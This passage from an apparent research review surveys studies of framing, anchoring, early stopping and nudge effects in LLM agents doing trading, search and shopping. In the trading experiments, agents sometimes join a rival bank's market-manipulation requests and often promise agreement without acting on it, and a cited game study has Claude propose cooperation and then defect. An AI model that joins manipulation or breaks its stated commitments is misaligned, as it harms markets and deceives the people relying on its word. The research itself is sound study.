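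The gap was much larger in what the agent said. On chat-only days, it agreed with 80% of loss-framed proposals and 13% of gain-framed ones. The graders saw only UBS's neutral wording, so they couldn't tell which condition a reply came from. A second grader gave the same label to 94% of a sample of replies. However, Margolin added this measure after the runs and counted promises about the future as agreement.

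Loss aversion could explain these gaps, but so could the fact that a promise of profit from a rival trader sounds more like a proposal to break the law than a warning about losses does. Margolin searched the agent's written reasoning for words such as "manipulation" and "collusion". They appeared in 38% of its replies to gain-framed requests to push the price, 17% of those to neutral requests and none of those to loss-framed requests. The agent may therefore have refused the gain-framed requests because it recognised the scheme, without giving losses any extra weight.

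When Margolin stopped the agent before its decision and asked whether the request was market manipulation, the probability of a "yes" was 27% for neutral requests and between 12% and 15% for all four framed kinds, including gain. The two measures of recognition give conflicting results for the gain wording, so the second explanation is also uncertain. UBS's messages don't include matched sums for the agent to win or lose, so the results can't be used to calculate a loss-aversion coefficient.

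### Changing the history and the latest request separately

By the time the agent received a framed request, it had already read many messages with the same framing. To find out whether the framing of the request or of the earlier messages mattered more, Margolin returned to saved decisions from the original episodes and changed the text in the model's context.

Each test began just before the agent responded to a request from UBS. Margolin gave the model either a neutral or a framed conversation up to that point, then UBS's latest request in either neutral or framed wording. Margolin then replaced the reasoning the agent would have written with fixed, neutral reasoning, and added up the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next orders in UBS's direction.

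When the conversation and the request were both neutral, the probability of complying with the request was 18.3%. The table shows the probabilities when one or both were framed.

| Wording | Only the latest request framed | Only the earlier conversation framed | Both framed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 29.7% | 43.5% | 46.0% |
| Gain | 24.6% | 41.1% | 40.5% |
| Blame | 26.6% | 44.5% | 54.3% |
| Credit | 25.9% | 33.5% | 36.3% |

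Framing only the earlier conversation raised the probability to 40.7% on average, and framing the latest request as well raised it to 44.4%. Margolin concludes that the earlier conversation accounted for nearly all of the rise. It accounted for most of it, but the exact share depends on which framing is added first. If the conversation is framed first, it accounts for 22.4 of the 26.1 points, or 86%. If the latest request is framed first, the conversation adds about 17.7 points, or 68%.

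This comparison is between one framed message and a long series of them, so it doesn't show that an old message matters more than a new one. The framed conversation also includes the agent's own replies and trades, which differed in the framed episodes.

The test comes close to the comparison needed to tell whether a framing effect grows, because it keeps the model and the measure the same while extending the framing from one message to a whole conversation. Measured against neutral wording, the effect roughly tripled, from about 8 points to 26. The gap between loss and gain hardly changed, at 5.1 points when only the latest request was framed and 5.5 when everything was. The gap between blame and credit grew from 0.7 points to 18. A long history of persuasion therefore made the model more willing to comply, but there is little sign that it strengthened the difference between losses and gains.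 With about ten episodes per wording, these differences are imprecise.

### Probabilities are not trades

All these percentages are probabilities read from the model, and Margolin didn't let it place new orders. They don't match its earlier behaviour very well. In the original episodes, gain-framed agents traded along with 10% of requests, while the probability for a fully gain-framed conversation was 40.5%. Gain wording more than doubled the probability under neutral wording, although it had no clear effect on trades.

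The fixed line of reasoning may explain part of this. Gain-framed agents often wrote that a request was manipulative before declining it, and the replay removed that step. The probabilities also leave out every request from 5 August, because the orders Margolin scored covered less than half of the model's possible replies on that day. In a different setting, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that a model's first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the answers it then wrote to multiple-choice questions.

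The probability also rose when Margolin had the model read a four-page list of phrases unrelated to silver just before UBS's request. A neutral list raised it from 26.8% to 31.5%, a list about loss ("Nothing remains") to 45.6%, and a list about gain ("Triumph") to 41.6%. Some of the rise in the replay test may therefore be a response to emotional language of any kind.

### Rewriting the agent's past refusals

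The earlier conversation contains messages from both UBS and the agent. Margolin separated their effects by rewriting the agent's chat messages, but not its past trades, in the episodes where a second bank endorsed UBS's requests.

In one version, Margolin replaced each refusal with a message the agent had written when complying in a different episode. This raised the probability of complying with later requests by 3.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 6.5). In the other version, a scripted message agreeing with UBS replaced every chat reply, and the probability rose by 14.6 points (7.7 to 22.3). The agent's own words therefore seem to influence its later decisions, as expected from the argument about an agent rereading its own offers. However, the larger increase comes from an artificial record, because even loss-framed agents didn't agree every time.

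A human trader's words had no such effect on trades. In another experiment, Margolin gave the agent lines written by the real Deutsche Bank trader and presented them as the agent's own. The agent traded on 12% of requests with no inherited lines, and on 10%, 17% and 12% with 1, 15 and 45 lines. Inheriting 15 lines did raise its agreement on chat-only days from 15% to 39%. Margolin takes the contrast to mean that a record must be in the agent's own voice to make it go along. But the rewriting test measured probabilities, while this experiment measured trades and was too small to detect a change of 3.5 points, which would amount to only two extra trades in 60 requests.

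There is broader evidence that a model's past replies affect its later ones, though not always for the worse. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models tasks such as coding and mathematics, revealing the instructions over several turns. They then replayed the same user messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Average scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on tasks with a right answer, the replacement turned 51% of failed conversations into successes and 15% of successful ones into failures. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that involved calling functions and fell by 0.13 on coding. Lengthening the replacements to match the original replies made almost no difference, so the content of the old replies mattered, not just their length.

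Refusals seem particularly persistent. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three open models sequences of similar questions. In one set of harmful requests, a model that had just refused a request refused the next one 90% of the time, compared with 33% after it had complied. Some of this pattern could arise just because neighbouring questions are similar, since a model that refuses one request for a weapon will probably refuse the next. Margolin's rewriting test avoids that problem by keeping the requests the same.

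### Trades stop while agreement continues

The agent's trades followed UBS less often as the framed history got longer, the opposite of what we would expect if that history made the agent more willing to go along. The effect of the loss wording on trades shrank by 6.3 points per request. With an average effect of 20 points, a linear decline would run from about 36 points at the first request to about 4 at the sixth. In fact, nearly all the trades that followed UBS came at the two requests in January.

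Framing may have lost its influence on trades, but the later requests may also have been harder to go along with. On 12 January, UBS asked the agent to push the price up through a particular customer's stop. On 8 June, UBS only hinted at what would happen "if you have stops". On 5 August, it suggested selling between 11:00 and 11:30, depending on the price. Every episode had the requests in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of earlier messages from the effect of the current message's content. Randomising the order would have made that possible.

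Joining UBS in January earned $0.03 million more than refusing, with an interval from a loss of $0.03 million to a gain of $0.08 million, so the agent probably didn't stop because it had learned that joining was unprofitable. The model also still registered the frame on 5 August. Margolin could distinguish loss-framed from neutral episodes by the model's internal activity that day, though the difference was about 30% smaller than at the first request.

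Verbal agreement with loss-framed and blame-framed proposals stayed high, at 76% and 75% of the agent's replies on trading days, compared with 17% for neutral proposals. These figures exclude the many times it didn't reply. In August, a loss-framed agent told UBS it would "keep an eye out" for the signal but then didn't trade.

The agent rarely traded along and agreed in response to the same request. It traded along 55 times across the five wordings and, judging from the published counts, also agreed in its chat reply in only two of those cases. Under the blame wording, it traded along 20 times and agreed 7 times, but never did both at the same request. This is partly because most of the trades came in January, while the agreement continued long afterwards, and partly because the agent sent no message in 56% of its trading-day responses to blame-framed lines. Margolin also graded only the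 direct reply to UBS, so a message sent a step later didn't count.

Agents in other experiments have also broken their word. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), pairs of models played a repeated game in which each could cooperate or defect. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while its opponent cooperated. By contrast, *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that poker-playing agents usually carried out the decision they had just stated, even when it didn't follow from their reasoning. This may be because a poker agent states its decision immediately before acting on it. The silver trader stated its agreement in a message to someone else, and on chat-only days it couldn't yet make the trades it had promised.

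The size and duration of the framing effect therefore depend on whether a study measures chat messages or trades. The effect on messages was large and lasted for the whole episode, while the effect on trades was smaller and had almost disappeared by the end.

### Memos from the agent's own management

Margolin also framed memos from the agent's management while keeping UBS's wording neutral, and ran five episodes for each kind of memo. The table shows how much silver the agent traded per day before its first chat with UBS.

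| Management's wording | Ounces traded per day | Traded along with UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 18,000 | 3% |
| Credit | 180,600 | 3% |
| Gain | 217,000 | 17% |
| Blame | 341,000 | 10% |
| Loss | 349,000 | 0% |

The framed memos raised trading volume 10- to 19-fold. But agents with loss memos didn't trade along with any of UBS's 30 requests, so heavy trading alone doesn't make an agent's orders match UBS's. When UBS used the loss wording too, participation rose from 0% to 20% while volume stayed about the same, at 320,500 ounces a day.

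These memos changed the results and consequences that management reported as well as the wording, so they do not isolate framing. An agent told that its desk has lost money has new information and may have good reason to trade differently. Margolin therefore treats the memos as a test of how earlier outcomes affect later risk-taking.

For people, that effect depends on whether a loss is final. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes experiments in which people took more risk after losses on paper and less after losses they had settled. People may also take more risk after a gain because they feel they are playing with someone else's money. Margolin suggests the agent did both, trading more after losses to get back to even and more after gains because it had winnings to spare. That fits the results, but the two ideas together could explain almost any increase. Gain memos raised volume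 12 times over neutral ones, while loss memos raised it only another 1.6 times over gain memos, so most of the rise did not come from the difference between gains and losses.

Letting agents choose their order size may also matter. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) compared bets fixed at $10 with bets that six models could set anywhere from $5 to $100. With variable bets, the models responded more strongly to winning and losing streaks. The share of games ending in bankruptcy also rose, from at most 3% with fixed bets to between 5% and 72%, depending on the model.

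Loss-framed agents traded 508,000 ounces more than gain-framed ones on 7 January and 172,000 more on 5 August, so the gap shrank over time but didn't disappear. The agents received an updated profit-and-loss figure before every trading session, so the remaining gap may not be a lasting effect of an early memo.

### The same requests to Ministral

Margolin repeated the main experiment with Ministral 3 14B. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes three model sizes, of which this is the largest. The model traded in line with 27% of neutral requests, 23% of loss-framed ones, 20% of gain-framed ones, 33% of blame-framed ones and 13% of credit-framed ones. None of the framed rates differed clearly from the neutral rate. A third model, Qwen3.5 9B, placed too few orders to show an effect.

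Five episodes per wording are too few to rule out an effect in Ministral as large as Gemma's. The agent never traded along in three of the neutral episodes, but did so at 83% and 50% of requests in the other two. If the 83% episode had also been 0%, the neutral rate would have been 10% instead of 27%, and the loss wording would have appeared to more than double the rate.

The neutral episodes had identical inputs and differed only in the random choices in text generation. Any lasting difference between them must therefore have come through what the agent had already written or done. Across all 25 episodes, agents that traded in line with the first request did so for 21% of later requests, compared with 4% for agents that declined the first. Some of that gap could reflect the different wordings, but it is consistent with early choices affecting later ones.

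Ministral's results may also help explain why Gemma stopped trading along. The published rates imply that Ministral joined in at the first request in 16 of 25 episodes, or 64%, but at only 15% of later requests. Framing had no clear effect on Ministral, so this drop makes it more likely that the later requests were harder to join.

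## Search and shopping with tools

The silver-trading agent had to read every message UBS sent it, but an agent with a search tool decides what to look for, which results to open and when to stop. An early item can therefore affect its answer in two ways. The agent may give the item too much weight, or it may stop before reading anything else.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026), Xiao and Yu tracked these choices in ten models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These three are much newer than the models in most of the bargaining and inventory experiments. The agents answered research questions and bought nothing, so the results apply to shopping only by analogy.

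### Two documents swap places

A program generated 200 small collections of documents about fictional people and events. One collection accompanies the question "Who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003?" Three of its documents give the correct answer, Ines Ashdown; two name Maren Morrow; and fifteen are irrelevant. Each document is about 18 words long.

The agent had three tool calls, and each search or opened document used one. The first page of results always contained one document for each candidate and one irrelevant document. The misleading document came first and the correct one second in half the trials, and the order was reversed in the other half.

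The table shows how many percentage points more often an agent gave the wrong name when the misleading document came first. The middle column gives the same difference for a version without search, in which the prompt contained all five relevant documents.

| Model | With search | All evidence supplied | Declined to choose, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
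| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

With search, Xiao and Yu detected effects of 7.6 to 66 points in nine models. The exception was Fable 5, which returned so many empty answers that its true effect could be anywhere from −8.5 to 28.5 points. When they supplied all the evidence, they detected an effect only in Qwen3-Next.

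When the misleading document came first, GLM-5 gave a definite answer in only about 9% of trials, and nearly all of those answers were wrong. Its small effect therefore doesn't mean that the model was robust to that document.

### A tie and a majority

The effect is almost zero without search and very large with it. Both versions use the same models and questions, a match that most other experiments lack, but they differ in difficulty, so search itself may not explain the whole change. An agent with all five documents can see that three support one name and two support the other. An agent that searches once and opens the top two documents sees one for each name.

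The text gives little help in breaking the tie. When Xiao and Yu asked Haiku 4.5 to tell the two kinds of document apart by their wording, it was right 59% of the time. An agent that always believes the first document will be right in half of all trials across the two orders, the same as if it guessed at random. Its answers depend entirely on the order, but this doesn't lower its accuracy unless it could have found more evidence.

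An effect of order would also be hard to detect in the version without search, because the models hardly ever gave the wrong name in either order. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the correct name in 125 of 200 trials when a misleading document came first and in 141 when a correct one did. For GLM-5, the counts were 60 and 73. The models could also decline to answer, so order may have changed some of these two models' answers from "correct" to "can't tell", though the differences could be due to chance. Xiao and Yu describe the version without search as a reference point, not as a test of equal difficulty.

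"Anchoring" has a looser meaning here than in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. The answer is one of two names, so it can't land partway between them, and this experiment has no anchoring index. The first document, unlike the number on the wheel, is also real evidence about the question. Ordinary search engines are designed to put the best result at the top, so an agent has some reason to trust a high rank, even though the order was arbitrary in this experiment.

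### Stopping early and sticking with the first document

A misleading early item can keep an agent from opening correct evidence, or it can sway the agent's answer even after the agent opens that evidence. Records of what each agent opened help separate these two effects. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened a document supporting the correct name in only 58 of 200 trials. It gave the wrong name in none of those 58 trials and in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax M2.5 opened a document supporting the correct name in 181 trials and still gave the wrong name in 66% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol opened one in 193 trials and gave the wrong name in 69% of them.

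Opus 5's errors therefore came from stopping early. MiniMax and Sol usually read both sides and chose the one they saw first. This is closer to anchoring, although a rule of breaking ties in favour of the first document would produce the same choices.

The agents chose what to open, so we can't conclude from these figures that making Opus 5 open the second document would have prevented its errors. It may have opened that document mainly in trials where it was already less likely to rely on the first. The search results also showed a few words of each document, often including part of the name, so an agent could come across the other candidate without opening anything.

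An earlier version of the experiment supports the idea that Opus 5 stopped too soon. In that version, agents could exceed the three-call limit by making several calls at once, and the order effect for Opus 5 was 7 points. When Xiao and Yu enforced the limit on every call, the effect rose to 36 points, while Haiku 4.5's only rose from 31 to 32. Both versions added a document at the top of the page instead of swapping two, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table. A tight budget can make one model look biased but have little effect on another.

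### A wrong guess and a dead end

In a second experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure, and asked the agent to check. The agents had eight tool calls. Compared with trials without a suggestion, accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for Sol, but Xiao and Yu detected no effect on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Sonnet 4.6.

The user's guess misled Luna by changing what it searched for and so what evidence it saw. The suggested name appeared in 79% of Luna's queries, compared with 14% when the user made no suggestion. The share of trials in which Luna found any document against the guess fell from 76% to about 21%. Sol never adopted the guess in the 66 trials where it opened a document against the guess, so its problem was finding the evidence. The search tool made this worse because it matched keywords, and a query containing a name mostly returns documents that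 mention that name.

Telling the agents to look for evidence against their leading answer raised accuracy by 30 points for Luna and 40 for Sol. The same instruction lowered accuracy by 10.5 points for MiniMax, even though MiniMax opened more of the opposing documents. The instruction only helped it find evidence, and its difficulty was in weighing that evidence.

A third experiment tested whether agents can leave an unproductive line of work. Each question required a chain of four documents. Before the agent began, Xiao and Yu filled its history with ten searches along a different chain that never reached the answer. Control agents got a history of the same shape and nearly the same length, but with searches for irrelevant documents. Each agent then had 12 calls of its own and counted as having switched if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive chain.

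| Model | No history | Neutral history | Dead-end history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 100% | 87% | 23.5% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Five other models | 100% | 100% | 92% to 96% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The neutral control makes this one of the better tests of how an agent's record affects its later steps. For Qwen3-Next, a long history of any kind accounts for 13 points of the drop, and the content of the dead end accounts for the other 63.5. The dead end had a much smaller effect or none in the other models, so most agents recovered from 10 wasted steps when they had 12 more. But switching doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Fable 5 is missing because its safety filter rejects invented tool histories.

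Xiao and Yu call this a sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already invested in it, but their own data give reasons to doubt the label. They also described the same dead-end work either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant, and detected no difference in switching for any model. An agent committed to its own effort should have switched less often when the work was described as its own. The prompt also told agents to continue from where they had left off, which is an instruction to stay on the path.

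### The first proposal in a simulated market

An agent that buys something can end its search by paying. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents represent customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for one. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's gain from a purchase is:

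gain = value × fit − price

The value is twice the average price of the items. Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, so a customer who buys the wrong meal loses the whole price.

The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first, but GPT-4.1 accepted a contractor's first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of only 4.5. The ratio depends heavily on chance when the third proposal is accepted only once or twice.

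Bansal and colleagues call this pattern both anchoring and satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. An anchored agent would read all three proposals and judge the later ones against the first, while a satisficing agent would not wait for the later ones. Bansal and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 never waited to compare alternatives in the conditions where they always took the first proposal. This is early stopping, as satisficing predicts. The first proposal therefore had no later price to influence, unlike an opening offer in bargaining.

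Another of their tests also suggests that early stopping explains the preference for the earliest proposal. When three identical businesses appeared together in a list of search results, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, whereas order mattered when options arrived one at a time. To settle the question, the market could hold back all the proposals until the last one arrives and then deliver them together in random order. If the preference disappeared, that would show early stopping had caused it.

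Stopping early can be costly in this market. Suppose three restaurants meet a customer's needs and each price is equally likely to fall anywhere from $8 to $12. The first proposal costs $10 on average, and the cheapest of the three costs $9 on average. If the meal is worth $20 to the customer, waiting for all three raises the average gain from $10 to $11. If the first restaurant instead lacks the required outdoor seating, a customer who accepts its proposal loses about $10 rather than gaining about $10. The published acceptance rates don't separate cases in which a later proposal was better from those in which it was the same, so they can't be used to calculate how much customers lost by stopping early.

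The habit may also explain why longer lists of search results made customers worse off. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals then arrive early. But most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was, so they may instead have picked worse ones.

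Bansal and colleagues also tested business descriptions, labeled "loss aversion", that falsely warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants. The strongest models mostly ignored the warnings. These warnings don't test loss aversion because they add a claim about the rivals' food.

### Paying to look inside a basket

An agent that accepts a default option also stops searching. Whether that is a mistake depends on how good the default is, which is easy to check in a game with known payoffs. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight models play such a game, which psychologists had previously used with people. They tested 14 models in a larger version of the study, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026).

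The player chooses one of several baskets, each with up to 10 of each kind of prize. The point value of each prize is visible, but the number of each kind in each basket is hidden. Revealing one number usually deducts 2 points. A basket with 4 prizes worth 17 points each and 6 worth 13 each earns 4 × 17 + 6 × 13 = 146 points, minus any deductions for revealing numbers. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and the best strategy earns about 184.

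In some rounds, the game offered a default basket before the player had revealed anything. People ended up with that basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% when it wasn't labeled as the default. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took it every time. Cherep and colleagues call such models hypersensitive, but the default was usually a good choice because it was the basket with the most prizes. In the 2025 results, the four models that always accepted it earned 179.5 points on average, while people earned 174.9.

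The same habit lowered the models' earnings when the game suggested a random basket. The game revealed the largest number in the suggested basket for free, which made the basket look better than it was. People accepted suggestions made at the start of a round about 35% of the time, and most of the older models accepted them far more often (99% for Claude 3 Haiku in the 2025 results). Without suggestions, GPT-4o earned 171 points, the same as people. With early suggestions, people earned 172 points and none of the eight models earned more than 159.

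Some suggestions came after the player had chosen a basket, and their effect varied by model. Many models accepted these late suggestions more often than people did, but o3-mini accepted them only 7% of the time, although it had accepted early ones more often than people did. People's estimated acceptance rate for late suggestions is 34% in the 2025 paper and 25% in the 2026 paper, although both rely on the same earlier experiment with people. The papers use different statistical models, which may explain the gap.

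Strong reasoning models behaved much more like people. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not differ significantly from people on defaults or on suggestions at either time. Varying one model's reasoning effort gives better evidence that reasoning causes this. GPT-5 took 99% of defaults and 64% of early suggestions with minimal reasoning, but with medium effort it took defaults less often than people did. In the rounds with defaults, low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort cost over 100 times as much.

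More reasoning didn't always help. In another condition, looking at one kind of prize cost 1 point instead of 3. When that prize wasn't the most valuable, Gemini 2.5 Pro started with it more often at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. However, the lower cost is a real reason to look there, so this condition can't isolate the effect of highlighting an item.

### Two tabs in a web shop

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), Cherep, Ma and colleagues moved from this game to a simulated web shop. Their software, ABxLab, changes a web page before the agent reads it. The agent started with two similar products open in separate tabs. It had up to ten actions, such as clicking, scrolling and switching tabs, to put the "best" one in its cart. The researchers instructed it to visit both tabs and take notes, so early stopping should matter less here than in Microsoft's market.

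Cherep and colleagues tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. They used 50 pairs of products and added one of ten sentences to one product's page, for example that it was a best seller or came with free shipping. They then repeated the test with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after making the prices equal too. The table gives the percentage-point change in the chance of choosing a product. "Matched" means that ratings and prices were equal.

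| Chooser | Higher rated | Cheaper | Added sentence | Added sentence, matched | Seen first, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 | −5.1 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 | −4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 | −47.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 | −39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 92.7 |
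| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

Most models responded much more strongly than people did to ratings, prices and added sentences, though a strong response isn't in itself a bias. An agent told only to pick the best product has good reason to choose the one with the higher rating or the lower price. When these are equal, a review site's recommendation is a reasonable way to decide. The human comparison is also limited. Thirty people made 50 choices each on a simple page that showed both products, without browsing, and only their response to the added sentences was statistically significant.

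The agents seem to follow a list of rules more than they weigh costs and benefits. Price mattered most when ratings were equal. Llama 4 Maverick was 30 percentage points more likely to choose the cheaper product in the ordinary pairs and 93 points more likely when the ratings matched. In a separate test, widening the price gap had little effect on choices once one product was clearly cheaper. An agent that follows such rules might pay far too much for a slightly higher rating.

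Adding a sentence about the user to the prompt could greatly change these responses. Expert recommendations had almost no effect when the prompt said that the user distrusted them, but the agents followed them almost every time when it said that the user valued them highly.

ABxLab's "negative framing" sentences do not test for a framing effect, because they gave the agent facts about what the buyer would get, either that a newer version of the product existed or that the shop would not accept returns. Both facts should make an agent less likely to choose the product, and both did.

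The order effects are harder to explain. In the fully matched pairs, 13 of the 17 models showed a significant effect of order, and 12 of those 13 chose the product they saw second more often. Anchoring on the first product would have produced the opposite result. The agent was probably still on the second product's page when it decided, so buying that product took one less step.

### What a sentence is worth in dollars

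*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, October 2026), a study of single shopping decisions, includes a true gain or loss framing. The researchers showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, but with an extra sentence in one product's description, and asked which it would recommend. They then raised the price of the product with the extra sentence in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point measures the sentence's value.

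A simple model shows what this measures. Suppose a sentence adds a fixed amount of appeal, and each 1% on the price takes some appeal away. The two products are then equally attractive when:

price increase = appeal of the sentence / appeal lost per 1% of price

If a sentence adds 2 units to a product's appeal, it offsets a 10% price increase for a model in which each 1% increase subtracts 0.2 units, and a 20% increase for one in which it subtracts 0.1. A high percentage can therefore mean that the sentence is persuasive or that the model is not very sensitive to price.

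For GPT-4o, a claim that a product was a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones, while a neutral sentence was worth 2%. At equal prices, the model chose the product with the added sentence about 100% of the time, whichever sentence it was, so a test that didn't vary the price would not have shown the difference between them.

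In the framing test, one description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product and the other said that 1 out of 10 returns it, which is the same information. The last column of the table shows how often a model chose the more expensive of two identical products when their prices differed by 10%.

| Model | Best-seller claim | "Keep" instead of "return" | Chose the more expensive product |
|---|---|---|---|
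| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 22.3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 1.6% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 7.6% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | over 110% | over 110% | 44% |

The positive wording affected GPT-4o's choices about as much as a $29 price difference on a $130 product. Price strongly influenced both GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, but the framing had a large effect on GPT-4o and none on Llama-3.3-70B. Nova Micro's figures mostly reflect how little price affected its choices.

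GPT-4o's 22.3% is also less reliable than it looks. At equal prices, the model chose the product with the positive wording 72% of the time, so a price increase of 22% lowered that share by only 22 points. This suggests that the wording overrode price in some trials and had little effect in others. If so, the average doesn't describe a typical choice. The experiment used six pairs of headphones and had no human comparison group. Buecheler and colleagues also warn that exact percentages can shift by several points when the question's wording changes.

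Since each trial was a single question, these results can serve as a rough one-shot comparison for the web shop. With two identical products at the same price, every model in the pricing study nearly always chose the one listed first. In the web shop, GPT-4o preferred the product it had seen second by 39.5 points. A preference for whatever is on the left or first in a list could explain both results, because the product that agents saw second was always in the left-hand tab, which also came first in the list of open tabs. The apparent reversal may therefore not be an effect of browsing.
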